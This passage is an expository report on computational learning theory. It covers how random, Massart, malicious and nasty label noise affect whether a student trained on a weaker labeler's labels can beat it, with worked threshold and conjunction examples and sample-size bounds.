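# Learning from wrong labels: what random, Massart, malicious and nasty noise imply for a student trained on a weaker labeler

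## The question and the models of label error

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives labeled inputs and produces a rule for labeling new ones. The labels may come from a person, a hand-written rule, or another trained model, perhaps a weaker one. Whatever the source, some of the labels are wrong. Computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves what algorithms can and cannot learn from data, has studied the effects of wrong labels since the mid-1980s. This report calls the source of the labels the *labeler* and the learner that trains only on those labels the *student*.

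Suppose a labeler is wrong on 10% of inputs. Whether a student trained on its labels can be wrong on fewer depends on how the labels go wrong. All the student's information about the right answers comes through the labeler, but the student also starts with an assumption about what kind of rule lies behind the labels. It may fail to reproduce the labeler's mistakes if they fit no rule of that kind, but if they do fit, it will learn them along with everything else. Theorists have defined several precise models of label error.

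### Learning from correct labels

The usual setting is the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes it as follows. The set of possible inputs has a probability distribution that the student does not know. A *target concept* c* gives every input its correct label, positive or negative. The student does not know c*, but it knows a *concept class* C, a set of functions that contains c*. It receives a sample of inputs drawn independently from the distribution, each with its correct label, and returns a *hypothesis*, its own rule for labeling inputs. If the hypothesis always comes from C, the student is a *proper* learner.

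Most of what follows uses one small example. The inputs are readings from a medical test, numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The correct label is positive at 0.5 or above and negative below. The student is designed to learn a single cutoff but isn't given its value, so its concept class is the set of all thresholds on the line.

An algorithm PAC-learns C if, for every target concept in C and every input distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a hypothesis that mislabels a fresh input with probability at most ε. The accuracy parameter ε allows for rare inputs that a finite sample can miss, and the confidence parameter δ allows for the chance that the sample is quite unlike the distribution it came from. In the easier *fixed-distribution* version, the student knows the input distribution and has to succeed only on that one.

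Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, give a short argument for how many examples this takes when the class is finite. A rule with error above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with n independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Summing this bound over the |C| rules in the class shows that n = (1/ε)(ln |C| + ln(1/δ)) examples leave at most a δ chance that any rule with error above ε still fits the whole sample. If cutoffs come only in hundredths, there are 101 of them, and 153 examples suffice for ε = δ = 0.05.

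With real-valued cutoffs the class is infinite, so ln |C| is useless. Its place is roughly taken by the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because a single reading can be positive or negative depending on the cutoff, but no cutoff makes the lower of two readings positive and the higher one negative. In *Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1*, Ben-David (2015) calls such classes the simplest non-trivial ones and restates the field's main theorem, that a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

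For those classes, a simple method called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM) always works when the labels are correct. ERM chooses the hypothesis in the class that disagrees with the fewest training labels. When every label is correct, that minimum is zero, and ERM returns some cutoff between the highest negative reading and the lowest positive one. Angluin and Laird point out that a single wrong label can leave no hypothesis in the class that fits the whole sample. ERM still returns a hypothesis in that case because it minimizes disagreements without requiring that there be none.

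Other methods are more brittle, and a single wrong label can ruin them. A student that sets its cutoff at the lowest positive reading does well on correct labels, but one false positive at 0.03 lowers the cutoff to 0.03, and more data cannot raise it again. Kearns and Vazirani, in the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, describe the same failure in a standard algorithm for learning conjunctions, which are rules of the form "this condition and that one and that one." The algorithm starts with every possible condition and deletes any that a positive example violates. If one negative example is labeled positive, the algorithm permanently deletes conditions that belong in the rule.

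### True error and label disagreement

Once labels can be wrong, "error" has two meanings. The *true error* of a hypothesis is the probability that it disagrees with the target concept on a fresh input. Its *label disagreement* is the probability that it disagrees with the labeler's label. The student can estimate only label disagreement, because all its labels come from the labeler. But it should be judged by true error, as it is in Kearns and Vazirani, where noise changes the data but the goal is still to approximate the target concept.

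A student's label disagreement can be a poor guide to its true error. Suppose the labeler applies a cutoff of 0.6 where the correct one is 0.5. It is then wrong on every reading from 0.5 up to 0.6, which is 10% of inputs. A student that also settles on 0.6 has a label disagreement of zero and a true error of 10%. More data will not help, since it would only fix the student's cutoff at 0.6 more exactly. Students at 0.5 and 0.7 both have a label disagreement of 10%, but their true errors are zero and 20% respectively. Judged by the labels, these two students are equally good, and both are worse than the student at 0.6.

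If the labeler instead uses the correct cutoff but mislabels one reading in ten at random, its error rate is still 10%. No cutoff reproduces these errors, so the student cannot copy them. A student with a cutoff of 0.5 disagrees with 10% of the labels, and those labels are all wrong. Determining whether a student can find 0.5 from such data requires a proof, but the labels no longer favor a cutoff of 0.6.

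A student *beats the labeler* if its true error is lower than the labeler's. With two possible labels, exactly one of the two is right wherever the student and the labeler differ, and they are right or wrong together everywhere else. So the student beats the labeler exactly when it is right in more than half of the cases where they differ, weighting cases by their probability. Reducing the error from 10% to 9% is enough, which is a much weaker requirement than PAC learning, where the student must be able to reach any given error ε, however small.

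### Errors by chance

Angluin and Laird's *random classification noise* is the mildest model of label error. Each label flips independently with the same probability η, below one half. They illustrate it with a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers from the results of luggage searches, which sometimes miss a stash or find contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveler's bag. The model suits a setting where one reliable mechanism picks the examples and a separate, unreliable one classifies them. The labels carry no information at η = 1/2, and above that they carry information about the opposite of the target concept.

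In the test example, random classification noise gives readings of 0.02 and 0.51 the same chance of a wrong label. Most labelers, however, make more mistakes on hard cases. *Massart noise* allows for this. Each label still flips independently, but the flip probability η(x) can vary with the input x, up to a bound η below one half. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) describes the noise as an adversary who sets these probabilities, which the student does not know. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues, 2015) calls the model a realistic generalization of random classification noise.

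The name "Massart noise" goes back to *Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006), which studies empirical risk minimization under margin conditions. The margin form, which *Localization of VC Classes* (2016) also uses, requires the correct label at every input to be more probable than the wrong one by at least some margin h. Bounding the flip probability by η is equivalent to requiring a margin of 1 − 2η.

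Under Massart noise, η is the highest probability of a wrong label allowed on any input, not the average error rate. A labeler that is wrong 40% of the time on readings between 0.4 and 0.6, and 2.5% of the time elsewhere, is wrong on 10% of inputs overall, like the labelers above, but its η is 0.4. Massart noise can describe this labeler, which is unsure near the boundary, but it cannot describe the labeler with the misplaced cutoff at any η, because that labeler is always wrong between 0.5 and 0.6.

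### Errors by an adversary

The remaining models drop the assumption that errors are well behaved. Kearns and Li argue in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that errors may be rare, but when they do happen, as with an occasionally faulty teacher or a hardware fault, there is little reason to expect them to take a convenient form. Theorists therefore let an adversary choose the errors. This does not assume that the labeler means harm. A guarantee that holds for the worst possible errors also holds for the labeler's actual errors, provided that they stay within the adversary's budget.

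Valiant proposed *malicious noise* in 1985. For each example independently, the student gets a correctly labeled example with probability 1 − η, and with probability η the adversary replaces both the input and the label with anything it likes. Kearns and Li give this adversary unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the target concept, the input distribution and the current state of the student's computation, but it cannot choose which examples to replace. In a sample of 100 readings with η = 0.1, it replaces about ten, perhaps with ten copies of 0.55 labeled negative. About ten of the original readings fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and about nine of those stay in the sample with their correct positive labels.

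*Nasty noise* removes that protection. In *PAC learning with nasty noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) let the adversary see the complete clean sample before choosing which examples to remove and what to replace them with. Only the number of replacements is random. It follows a binomial distribution with probability η per example, so it is about an η fraction of the sample. With 100 readings and η = 0.1, the adversary can replace about ten readings, which is roughly the number between 0.5 and 0.6. If it removes all of those, the sample no longer distinguishes a cutoff of 0.5 from one of 0.6. Kearns and Li had already mentioned an adversary of roughly this strength, which can alter a fixed fraction of the sample in any way. They had in mind bursts of errors from transmission equipment that fails repeatedly over a short period.

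In *label-only nasty noise*, known in the literature as nasty classification noise, the adversary again sees everything and chooses which examples to corrupt, but it may change only their labels. Here the adversary would leave the readings between 0.5 and 0.6 unchanged and mark them negative. A labeler with a cutoff of 0.6 would have produced the same sample.

*Agnostic noise* is closely related. In the version used in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026), the adversary commits in advance to a labeling function, possibly a randomized one, that differs from the target concept with probability at most η, and this function labels the examples. A labeler with a fixed wrong cutoff is such a function. The word "agnostic" can mislead because the older and more common form of agnostic learning has a different goal. As Servedio describes it, the labels may come from any distribution,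 and the student must achieve a label disagreement close to the lowest that any concept in the class achieves. By that standard, the student that copied the 0.6 cutoff did perfectly. Blanc explicitly separates label disagreement from true error, and only a guarantee about true error can settle whether a student beats its labeler.

The adversarial models differ in whether chance or the adversary picks the corrupted examples, and in whether the input can change or only the label. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes malicious from nasty noise by who picks the examples. Massart noise fits the same scheme if chance picks each example with probability η and an adversary then looks at the input and decides whether to flip the label. Each input then has its own flip probability between 0 and η, as the definition requires. If the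 adversary flips every label it can, the result is random classification noise.

| | Only the label can change | The input can change too |
|---|---|---|
| Chance picks the examples | Massart noise | Malicious noise |
| The adversary picks the examples | Label-only nasty noise | Nasty noise |

At the same η, moving down or to the right never makes the student's task easier. A nasty adversary can imitate a malicious one by tossing a coin to decide whether to corrupt each example, and an adversary that can change inputs can leave them alone. We can't rank malicious noise against label-only nasty noise from the definitions alone, since each adversary has a power that the other lacks.

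If noise can change the inputs as well as the labels, the sample may misrepresent the distribution on which the student will have to perform. Angluin and Laird raised this problem for examples sent over a noisy line. It does not arise when only labels change, because the inputs still reflect which cases are common and which are rare. Changed inputs also make the labeler's own error rate unclear, since some examples no longer record its answer to any input. The natural benchmark is then the corruption rate η, and a student does well if its true error is below η.

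The box a real labeler belongs in depends partly on how the data was produced. Collecting the inputs first and then asking a weaker model to label them rules out the right-hand column, but that column remains possible if the weaker model also writes or selects the inputs. Choosing between the rows is harder because it depends on whether the labeler's mistakes are scattered or concentrated, and the student has no correct labels to check them against.

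### Randomized hypotheses and computing time

So far every hypothesis has been *deterministic*, meaning that it assigns each input one fixed label. A *randomized* hypothesis assigns each input a probability of each label, so its true error is an average over its random choices of label as well as over the inputs. Blanc compares a randomized hypothesis to a weather forecast, where a probability of rain is more useful than a yes or no.

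Randomization can lower the worst-case error when a single input has a high probability. Suppose the testing machine rounds its readings so that 10% of them are exactly 0.55, and the sample doesn't show whether the correct label there is positive or negative. A deterministic student must give all of those readings the same label, so its worst-case true error is 10%. A student that answers positive at random half the time has a true error of 5% whichever label is correct. If the doubtful readings were instead spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.6, and the sample didn't show which end the correct cutoff was at, a deterministic student could get the same 5% by placing its cutoff at 0.55.

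Some limits on learning come from the data and others from computing time. An *information-theoretic* limit holds however much computing power the student has, because the sample does not contain the information it needs. A *computational* limit applies only to efficient algorithms, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. For thresholds the distinction hardly matters, because ERM only has to sort the readings and try a cutoff in each gap.

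With 100 yes-or-no attributes there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible conjunctions, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, because each attribute can appear, appear negated or be absent. The sample-size formula for finite classes depends on this number only through its logarithm, so about 2,260 correctly labeled examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. No computer could check every conjunction against those examples, but the deletion algorithm finds a good one quickly if the labels are correct. It fails when some labels are wrong, and a student searching for the conjunction with the fewest disagreements may then have to try every candidate.

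Theorists often set this difficulty aside by assuming an *ERM oracle*, a subroutine that takes any labeled sample and returns the concept that disagrees with the fewest of its labels. Blanc measures the efficiency of most of his algorithms by how many times they call the oracle. An algorithm that makes few calls is fast only for classes where ERM is fast.

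## Proofs that independent random errors can be removed

Under random classification noise, a student with enough labels can approximate the target concept as closely as desired, even if the labeler is wrong on 40% of inputs. The proof starts by calculating how often a hypothesis disagrees with the labels.

Suppose a hypothesis has true error e and each label flips independently with probability η. The hypothesis disagrees with a label in two cases. Either the hypothesis is wrong and the label is right, which has probability e(1 − η), or the hypothesis is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)η. Adding the two gives

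label disagreement = η + (1 − 2η) × true error.

We can multiply the probabilities only because the label is equally likely to flip whether or not the hypothesis is wrong on that input. Since η is below one half, the factor 1 − 2η is positive, so a hypothesis with lower true error always has lower label disagreement. The target concept has zero true error, so its label disagreement is η, the lowest possible.

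In the medical test example with η = 0.1, cutoffs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 disagree with 10%, 18% and 26% of the labels. The correct cutoff, 0.5, still matches the labels best when errors are random, whereas 0.6 matched them better than 0.5 when the labeler's cutoff was misplaced.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) points out that the ranking holds even if the student's class does not contain the target concept. With enough noisy labels, ERM then finds the closest approximation in the class.

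### How many noisy labels are enough

The identity concerns exact probabilities, and a student has only a finite sample. Angluin and Laird worked out how large the sample must be for a finite class of N hypotheses. They assume that the student knows an upper bound η_b on the noise rate, itself below one half, and they prove that ERM returns a hypothesis with true error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is at least

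m = 2 / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²) × ln(2N/δ).

A hypothesis is bad if its true error is at least ε. By the identity, its expected label disagreement exceeds the target concept's by at least s = ε(1 − 2η_b). ERM can choose a bad hypothesis only if the target concept's disagreement on the sample is at least η + s/2 or the bad hypothesis's is at most η + s/2. Either way, a sample average differs from its expected value by at least s/2. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of each such deviation by e^(−ms²/2). With m as above, this is δ/(2N), and summing over the N hypotheses keeps the total probability of failure below δ.

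With ε = 0.01, a noise bound of 0.3, a million hypotheses and δ = 0.05, the gap s is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004. If the actual noise rate is 0.3, the student therefore has to distinguish a disagreement rate of 30% from one of 30.4%. The first factor in the formula is 2/(0.0001 × 0.16) = 125,000, and the logarithm of 40 million is about 17.5, so about 2.19 million examples are enough. With correct labels, the formula for finite classes gives 1,682 examples.

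Most of that 1,300-fold difference comes from the method of proof. Angluin and Laird mention that Laird's doctoral thesis has a better bound, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². A direct comparison of a bad hypothesis with the target concept shows why this is possible. The two get the same score on every input where they agree, so only the inputs where they differ matter. On those inputs each label favors the target concept with probability 1 − η, and the bad hypothesis can win or tie only if at least half of the labels there are wrong. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to those labels alone gives

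m = ln(N/δ) / (ε(1 − e^(−(1 − 2η_b)²/2))),

which is about 21,900 examples in the same case. Roughly 219 of them fall where a hypothesis with 1% error differs from the target concept, and that is enough for the 70% of correct labels to outvote the 30% of wrong ones, even with a million hypotheses competing. Random errors at a rate of 30% therefore multiply the amount of data by about 13.

The cost rises steeply as the noise bound approaches one half. The table keeps the other values fixed.

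| Noise bound η_b | 1/(1 − 2η_b)² | Examples by Angluin and Laird's bound | Examples by the direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 547,000 | 6,100 |
| 0.3 | 6.25 | 2.19 million | 21,900 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 8.75 million | 84,900 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 35 million | 337,000 |
| 0.49 | 2,500 | 875 million | 8.4 million |

The number of examples needed grows with 1/(1 − 2η)² because noise shrinks the gap between good and bad hypotheses by the factor 1 − 2η, and detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many examples. No algorithm avoids this growth. Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, compare the information a student needs to identify the target concept with the information in its sample. A label that is wrong with probability 0.3 carries at most 0.12 bits about the correct one, and a label that is wrong with probability 0.49 carries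 at most 0.0003 bits. For unions of intervals on a line, they prove that the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to log(1/ε)/(ε(1 − 2η)²) once η is bounded away from zero. They also show that Laird's analysis of ERM gives a matching upper bound.

For an infinite class, the VC dimension again roughly takes the place of the logarithm of N. Angluin and Laird report that the same classes are learnable under random classification noise as from correct labels. This assumes unlimited computing time, and learning from the noisy labels takes more examples.

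### Estimating an unknown noise rate

The labeler's error rate, η, is rarely known. Under random classification noise, a student can estimate it from the noisy labels alone, because η is the lowest rate at which any hypothesis in the class disagrees with those labels.

The student needs a bound strictly between η and one half, but the width of that gap is not known in advance. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with a guess of 1/4. In round r, the student draws a fresh sample and finds the lowest rate at which any hypothesis disagrees with its labels. If that rate is below the current guess by more than 1/2^(r+2), the procedure stops. Otherwise, it halves the remaining distance to one half, so the next guesses are 3/8, 7/16, and so on.

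If the true rate is 0.3, again with a million hypotheses and δ = 0.05, the sample sizes Diochnos gives come to 583, 2,419 and 10,027 for the first three rounds.

- In round 1 the student would stop below 0.125. The sample is large enough to place the minimum within 0.125 of 0.3, so the student goes on.
- In round 2 the stopping point is 0.3125, so close to 0.3 that the student may stop with a bound of 3/8 or continue.
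- In round 3 the stopping point is about 0.406, and the student stops with a bound of 7/16.

The whole search takes at most about 13,000 examples. However, it leaves the student with a looser bound than 0.3, which raises the later sample size by a factor of 2.6 or 10.2. Diochnos proves that the distance from the bound to one half is at least a quarter of the true distance, so this factor cannot exceed 16.

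The estimate depends on the errors being random. If the labeler uses a cutoff of 0.6 instead of 0.5, some hypothesis fits its labels perfectly, and the student stops in round 1 with no sign that 10% of the labels are wrong.

### Learning from averages

These results assume that the student can find the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements with the labels. This is easy for some classes. Diochnos gives the example of functions that depend only on how many of the input's attributes are present. For each count, the student takes a majority vote among the labels. Angluin and Laird proved that the search is NP-hard for conjunctions, even when no condition is negated. A fast method would also find the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link, a problem with no known efficient algorithm.

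A student can also learn without minimizing disagreements. In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, Kearns (1998) identified a large family of efficient algorithms that can be made to tolerate random errors. In his *statistical query* model, the student never sees individual examples. It submits a yes-or-no question about a labeled example, such as "is the fever absent and the label positive?", together with a tolerance τ. The answer may be any number within τ of the probability that a random, correctly labeled example gets a yes. To keep the model realistic, Kearns requires that each question be quick to evaluate and that 1/τ grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

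An algorithm that learns in this model must succeed whatever the errors in the answers, as long as they are within the tolerance. So if the student can compute answers that accurately from noisy labels, the algorithm will work just as it would with correct labels.

Aslam (1995), in *Noise Tolerant Algorithms for Learning and Searching*, gives the simplest way to compute them. Let P be the frequency of yes answers with correct labels, which the student wants to know, and let Q be the frequency if every correct label were reversed. On the noisy labels, the student observes a frequency A, a mixture of the two:

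A = (1 − η)P + ηQ.

It then reverses all its noisy labels and asks the same question again. This gives a frequency B, in which P and Q have changed places:

B = (1 − η)Q + ηP.

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − η and the second by η, and then subtracting, eliminates Q:

P = ((1 − η)A − ηB) / (1 − 2η).

Kearns's original formula achieves the same result by separating the inputs on which the label affects the answer from those on which it doesn't. Both versions divide by 1 − 2η, which magnifies sampling error, so the number of examples again grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², and also with 1/τ².

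### A query worked by hand

Suppose the target concept labels a patient positive if the patient has both a fever and a cough. The student also has a record of whether each patient has a rash. Each symptom is present in half of all patients, independently of the others, and 20% of labels flip at random.

The deletion algorithm for conjunctions would drop fever from the rule as soon as it saw one patient without fever whose label had been flipped from negative to positive. A student that uses statistical queries instead estimates how often a patient has no fever and a positive label. With correct labels, that frequency would be zero.

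Of 10,000 patients, about 5,000 have no fever. All of them should have negative labels, but about 1,000 have positive ones. So A is 0.10, and B, which counts patients without fever whose noisy label is negative, is 0.40. The corrected answer is

(0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.40) / 0.6 = 0,

and the student keeps fever in the rule. For rash, about 1,750 of the 5,000 patients without one have positive labels and 3,250 have negative labels. The same formula gives (0.8 × 0.175 − 0.2 × 0.325)/0.6 = 0.125. One patient in eight really is positive without a rash, so a rash cannot be a requirement, and the student drops it.

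The correction depends on the noise rate. If the student assumed 10% noise, it would get 0.0625 for fever and wrongly drop the condition. If it assumed 30%, it would get −0.125, which is impossible for a probability. Kearns solved this by running the whole algorithm once for each of many closely spaced guesses at η and keeping the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest labels. By the identity, that hypothesis also has the lowest true error of those produced, up to sampling error. Aslam reduced the number of guesses by spacing them more widely where the noise rate is low, since precision matters most near one half.

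In *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, Kearns and Vazirani turn such queries into a full algorithm for n attributes. The student ignores any condition that fails on less than a fraction ε/(8n) of inputs, because leaving it out can add little error. It also rejects any condition that fails on positive examples at least that often. There are 2n conditions, counting negated ones, so wrongly omitted conditions and wrongly kept ones each add at most 2n × ε/(8n) = ε/4 to the true error.

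The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it can need a great deal of data. With 100 attributes and ε = 0.05, the threshold is 0.0000625. Estimating 200 probabilities to that accuracy under 20% noise takes about three billion examples if the student uses Hoeffding's inequality to set the sample size. The direct comparison above would need only about 13,700 examples, but the student would have to search 5 × 10⁴⁷ conjunctions. More careful designs narrow the difference. Kearns adapted a method for conjunctions with few relevant attributes so that the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the total number of attributes.

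Before Kearns's work, researchers had built noise-tolerant algorithms one class at a time. Kearns showed that practically every class then known to be efficiently learnable from correct labels could also be learned from statistical queries, and therefore from labels randomly corrupted at any rate below one half. His examples include axis-aligned rectangles and, for symmetric input distributions, linear separators. The notable exception is the class of parity functions, which depend on whether an odd or even number of attributes in some subset are active. Some general-purpose techniques also cannot be made fully noise-tolerant. Boosting combines many weak hypotheses into a strong one, but Kalai and Servedio proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient black-box version can reduce the error below the noise rate.

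### A weak predictor as the labeler

The results so far assume that the flips are random. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) describes a setting in which a weak predictor produces errors of this kind. Each input has two parts, called *views*. In their example, the task is to recognize the home pages of university courses, and the two views of a web page are the text on the page and the text of the links that point to it. Blum and Mitchell assume that either view alone determines the correct label, and that the two views are independent given that label. This means that among course pages, the words on the page give no information about the words in the links, and the same is true among all other pages.

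The labeler is a crude rule that uses only the page text, such as "label the page positive if it contains the word *handouts*." The student receives only the link text and the labeler's labels. The labeler makes many mistakes, but whether it errs on a course page depends on the page text, which is independent of the link text, so the mistakes look random to the student.

The coin is not the same for both classes. Let p be the fraction of pages that are course pages, c the fraction that the labeler marks positive, and q the fraction of those marked pages that really are course pages. Blum and Mitchell derive two flip rates:

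- a course page gets a negative label with probability α = 1 − qc/p;
- any other page gets a positive label with probability β = (1 − q)c/(1 − p).

In *class-dependent noise*, the flip rate depends only on the correct label. Blum and Mitchell prove that any class learnable under random classification noise is also learnable under class-dependent noise as long as the two flip rates, α and β, sum to less than 1, so one of them may exceed one half.

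Suppose that 22% of pages are course pages, that 10% contain "handouts," and that 66% of those are course pages. Then α is 0.70 and β is about 0.044. The labeler misses most course pages and is wrong on 18.8% of all pages. Plain ERM fails on these labels because the student would choose a useless hypothesis that labels every page negative, which disagrees with only 10% of the labels, over the target concept, which disagrees with 18.8%.

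Blum and Mitchell's remedy is to randomly flip some occurrences of the label that is wrong too often, until both classes have the same error rate. Here the student turns each negative label positive with probability (α − β)/(α + 1 − β), about 0.40. Course pages and other pages then both have wrong labels with probability α/(α + 1 − β), about 0.42. The labels are now wrong more than twice as often as before, but the errors are random classification noise with a rate below one half, so the identity holds again and the target concept has the lowest disagreement. At that rate 1/(1 − 2η)² is about 42, so the student needs more data. If it does not know α and β, it can try every possible number of flips and compare the resulting hypotheses on separate examples.

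The theorem follows from this reduction. Blum and Mitchell call a predictor *weakly useful* if it marks at least a fraction γ of inputs positive, and if an input it marks positive is truly positive with probability at least γ higher than a random input. They require 1/γ to be at most polynomial in the size of the problem. The two flip rates then sum to at most 1 − 4γ². If the class for the second view is learnable under random classification noise, the student can reach any accuracy using only unlabeled inputs and the weak predictor. In the example, a labeler that is wrong on 18.8% of pages could train a student that is wrong on 1%, or on 0.1%.

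Blum and Mitchell also tried a practical version on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments. They trained one classifier on page text and one on link text, starting from 12 correctly labeled pages. In each of 30 rounds, both classifiers labeled the few pages they were most confident about and added them to a shared training set. Averaged over five random splits of the data, the error of the page classifier fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, and the error of the two classifiers combined fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. The link classifier barely improved, from 12.4% to 11.6%. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for the theorem, because the experiment covers one task and its procedure, which selects the most confident labels, differs from the one in the proof.

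Independence is also a very strong condition, as Blum and Mitchell acknowledge. It implies that any text found on a course page can occur with any link text that points to course pages. Texts that can occur together must have the same correct label, so all the course material forms one connected group and everything else forms another. Only four labelings give each group a single label: the correct one, its reverse, all positive and all negative. The unlabeled pages therefore narrow the choice to these four, and the weak predictor is needed only to choose among them. Blum and Mitchell take this as a sign that the assumption is less plausible than it first appears, and later theorems replace it with a weaker condition called expansion.

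Independence could fail on real pages if, for example, seminars rarely have handouts and links to them usually contain the word "seminar." The labeler would then give nearly all seminar pages a negative label, and the student could identify those pages from the link text. A rule that treats "seminar" as a negative sign would fit the labels better than the correct rule does. The flip rate averaged over all course pages would still be α, but it would be close to 1 on seminar pages, and more data would make the student more likely to learn the wrong rule.

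## Proofs for errors whose rate varies from input to input

Under Massart noise, the flip probability η(x) varies with the input, up to the bound η. *PAC-Learning with General Class Noise Models* (Jabbari, Holte and Zilles, 2012) gives the example of character recognition, where people mislabel a character more often the more it resembles another. If computing time is unlimited, a student can still use ERM to approximate the target concept as closely as desired.

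### Why the target concept still fits the labels best

Take any hypothesis f and compare it with the target concept c*. On inputs where the two agree, they match or miss the label together. On an input x where they differ, exactly one of them matches the label. With probability 1 − η(x) the label is right and f disagrees with it. With probability η(x) the label is wrong and c* disagrees with it. So f is more likely than c* to disagree with the label at x, by (1 − η(x)) − η(x) = 1 − 2η(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

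label disagreement of f − label disagreement of c* = E[(1 − 2η(x)) × 1{f(x) ≠ c*(x)}],

where E is the average over inputs and 1{…} equals 1 where f and c* differ and 0 elsewhere. The left-hand side is f's *excess label disagreement*. The average of 1{…} alone is f's true error, and 1 − 2η(x) is never below 1 − 2η. Therefore

true error ≤ excess label disagreement / (1 − 2η).

If every η(x) equals η, the two sides are equal, and this is the identity for random classification noise.

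The labeler from the earlier example is wrong 40% of the time on readings between 0.4 and 0.6 and 2.5% of the time elsewhere. The correct cutoff of 0.5 disagrees with 10% of its labels, a cutoff of 0.6 with 12%, and a cutoff of 0.7 with 21.5%. For 0.6 the bound is exact, since the excess disagreement of 0.02 divided by 0.2 equals the true error of 10%. For 0.7 the bound is 57.5%, far above the true error of 20%, because most of the excess comes from readings between 0.6 and 0.7, where the labels are wrong 2.5% of the time rather than the worst-case 40%.

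Label disagreement ranks all hypotheses correctly under random noise, but under Massart noise it is only certain to rank the target concept first. Suppose the target is a cutoff of 0.5, and the labeler errs 40% of the time between 0.5 and 0.6 and never elsewhere. A cutoff of 0.6 then disagrees with the labels 2 percentage points more often than the target does, and a cutoff of 0.45 disagrees 5 points more often, although 0.45 has half the true error. A student choosing between only these two cutoffs would pick 0.6. With enough data, the inequality limits ERM's true error to at most 1/(1 − 2η) times that of the best hypothesis in the class.

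The student's method of estimating η also fails. The lowest rate at which any hypothesis in the class disagrees with the labels now estimates the average of η(x), not its upper bound. For the labeler with a 10% average and an η of 0.4, Angluin and Laird's search would normally stop in its first round with a bound of 1/4. The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² would then be 4 when it should be 25, so the student would collect about a sixth of the examples that the guarantee requires.

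### How fast the error falls

With a finite sample, ERM can choose f over c* only if the sampling error is at least as large as f's excess, E. The comparison between f and c* depends only on inputs where they differ, so its variance per example is at most f's true error. If h is the margin 1 − 2η, the inequality bounds that variance by E/h. Over n examples, the sampling error is then about √(E/(hn)), which is at least E only when E is about 1/(hn) or smaller. Hypotheses closer to c* can therefore be compared with it more precisely. Without a margin, the variance could stay near 1 however small E was, and the student could rule out only excesses above about 1/√n.

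Massart and Nédélec turned this into rates for any class of VC dimension V. They proved that ERM's expected excess is at most a constant times

- (V/(nh)) × (1 + ln(nh²/V)) if h is above √(V/n);
- √(V/n) if h is at or below that value.

Massart and Nédélec also proved that no method can improve on the smaller of V/(nh) and √(V/n) by more than a constant factor. The remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds is a logarithmic factor, which some classes require, including linear separators in two or more dimensions, and others do not. Earlier bounds depended on the labeler's average error rate and gave the fast rate only when that average was close to zero. Massart and Nédélec's theorem gives the fast rate even when a quarter of the labels are wrong, provided that the error rate on any one input is not much higher than that.

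We divide by h once more to bound the true error. The table shows the resulting bounds for V = 10 and 100,000 examples, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Noise bound η | Margin h | Excess label disagreement | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0125% | 0.016% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.025% | 0.063% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.5% | 25% |
| 0.499 | 0.002 | 1% | no guarantee |

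In the last row the margin is below √(V/n), so the slow rate applies. The student's label disagreement is still within about one percentage point of the best possible, but dividing that point by the margin of 0.002 gives a bound on true error above 100%, which guarantees nothing. A meaningful guarantee takes more than about V/h² examples, which is 2.5 million in this row.

The second division also explains why published sample sizes differ. Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025), in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, measure excess label disagreement, so their sample size has one factor of 1/(1 − 2η). Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions*, measure true error, so theirs has two factors, giving d/(ε(1 − 2η)²) for linear separators in d dimensions. For a finite class F, *Is Multi-Distribution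 Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (2026) uses the variance argument to derive ln(|F|/δ)/(ε(1 − 2η)), up to a constant, in a few lines, where ε is again excess disagreement.

Alexandre Tsybakov's weaker condition lets η(x) approach one half, as long as few inputs have η(x) near one half. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) proved that the best possible excess error then falls as (V/n)^(1/(2−α)), where α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when such inputs are rarer.

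### An adversary limited to random examples

Sloan (1989) studied the model before it had its current name. His doctoral thesis, *Computational Learning Theory*, calls it *malicious misclassification noise*. This is the version described earlier, in which each example is selected with probability η and an adversary then decides whether to flip its label. Sloan gives the adversary unlimited computing power and complete knowledge.

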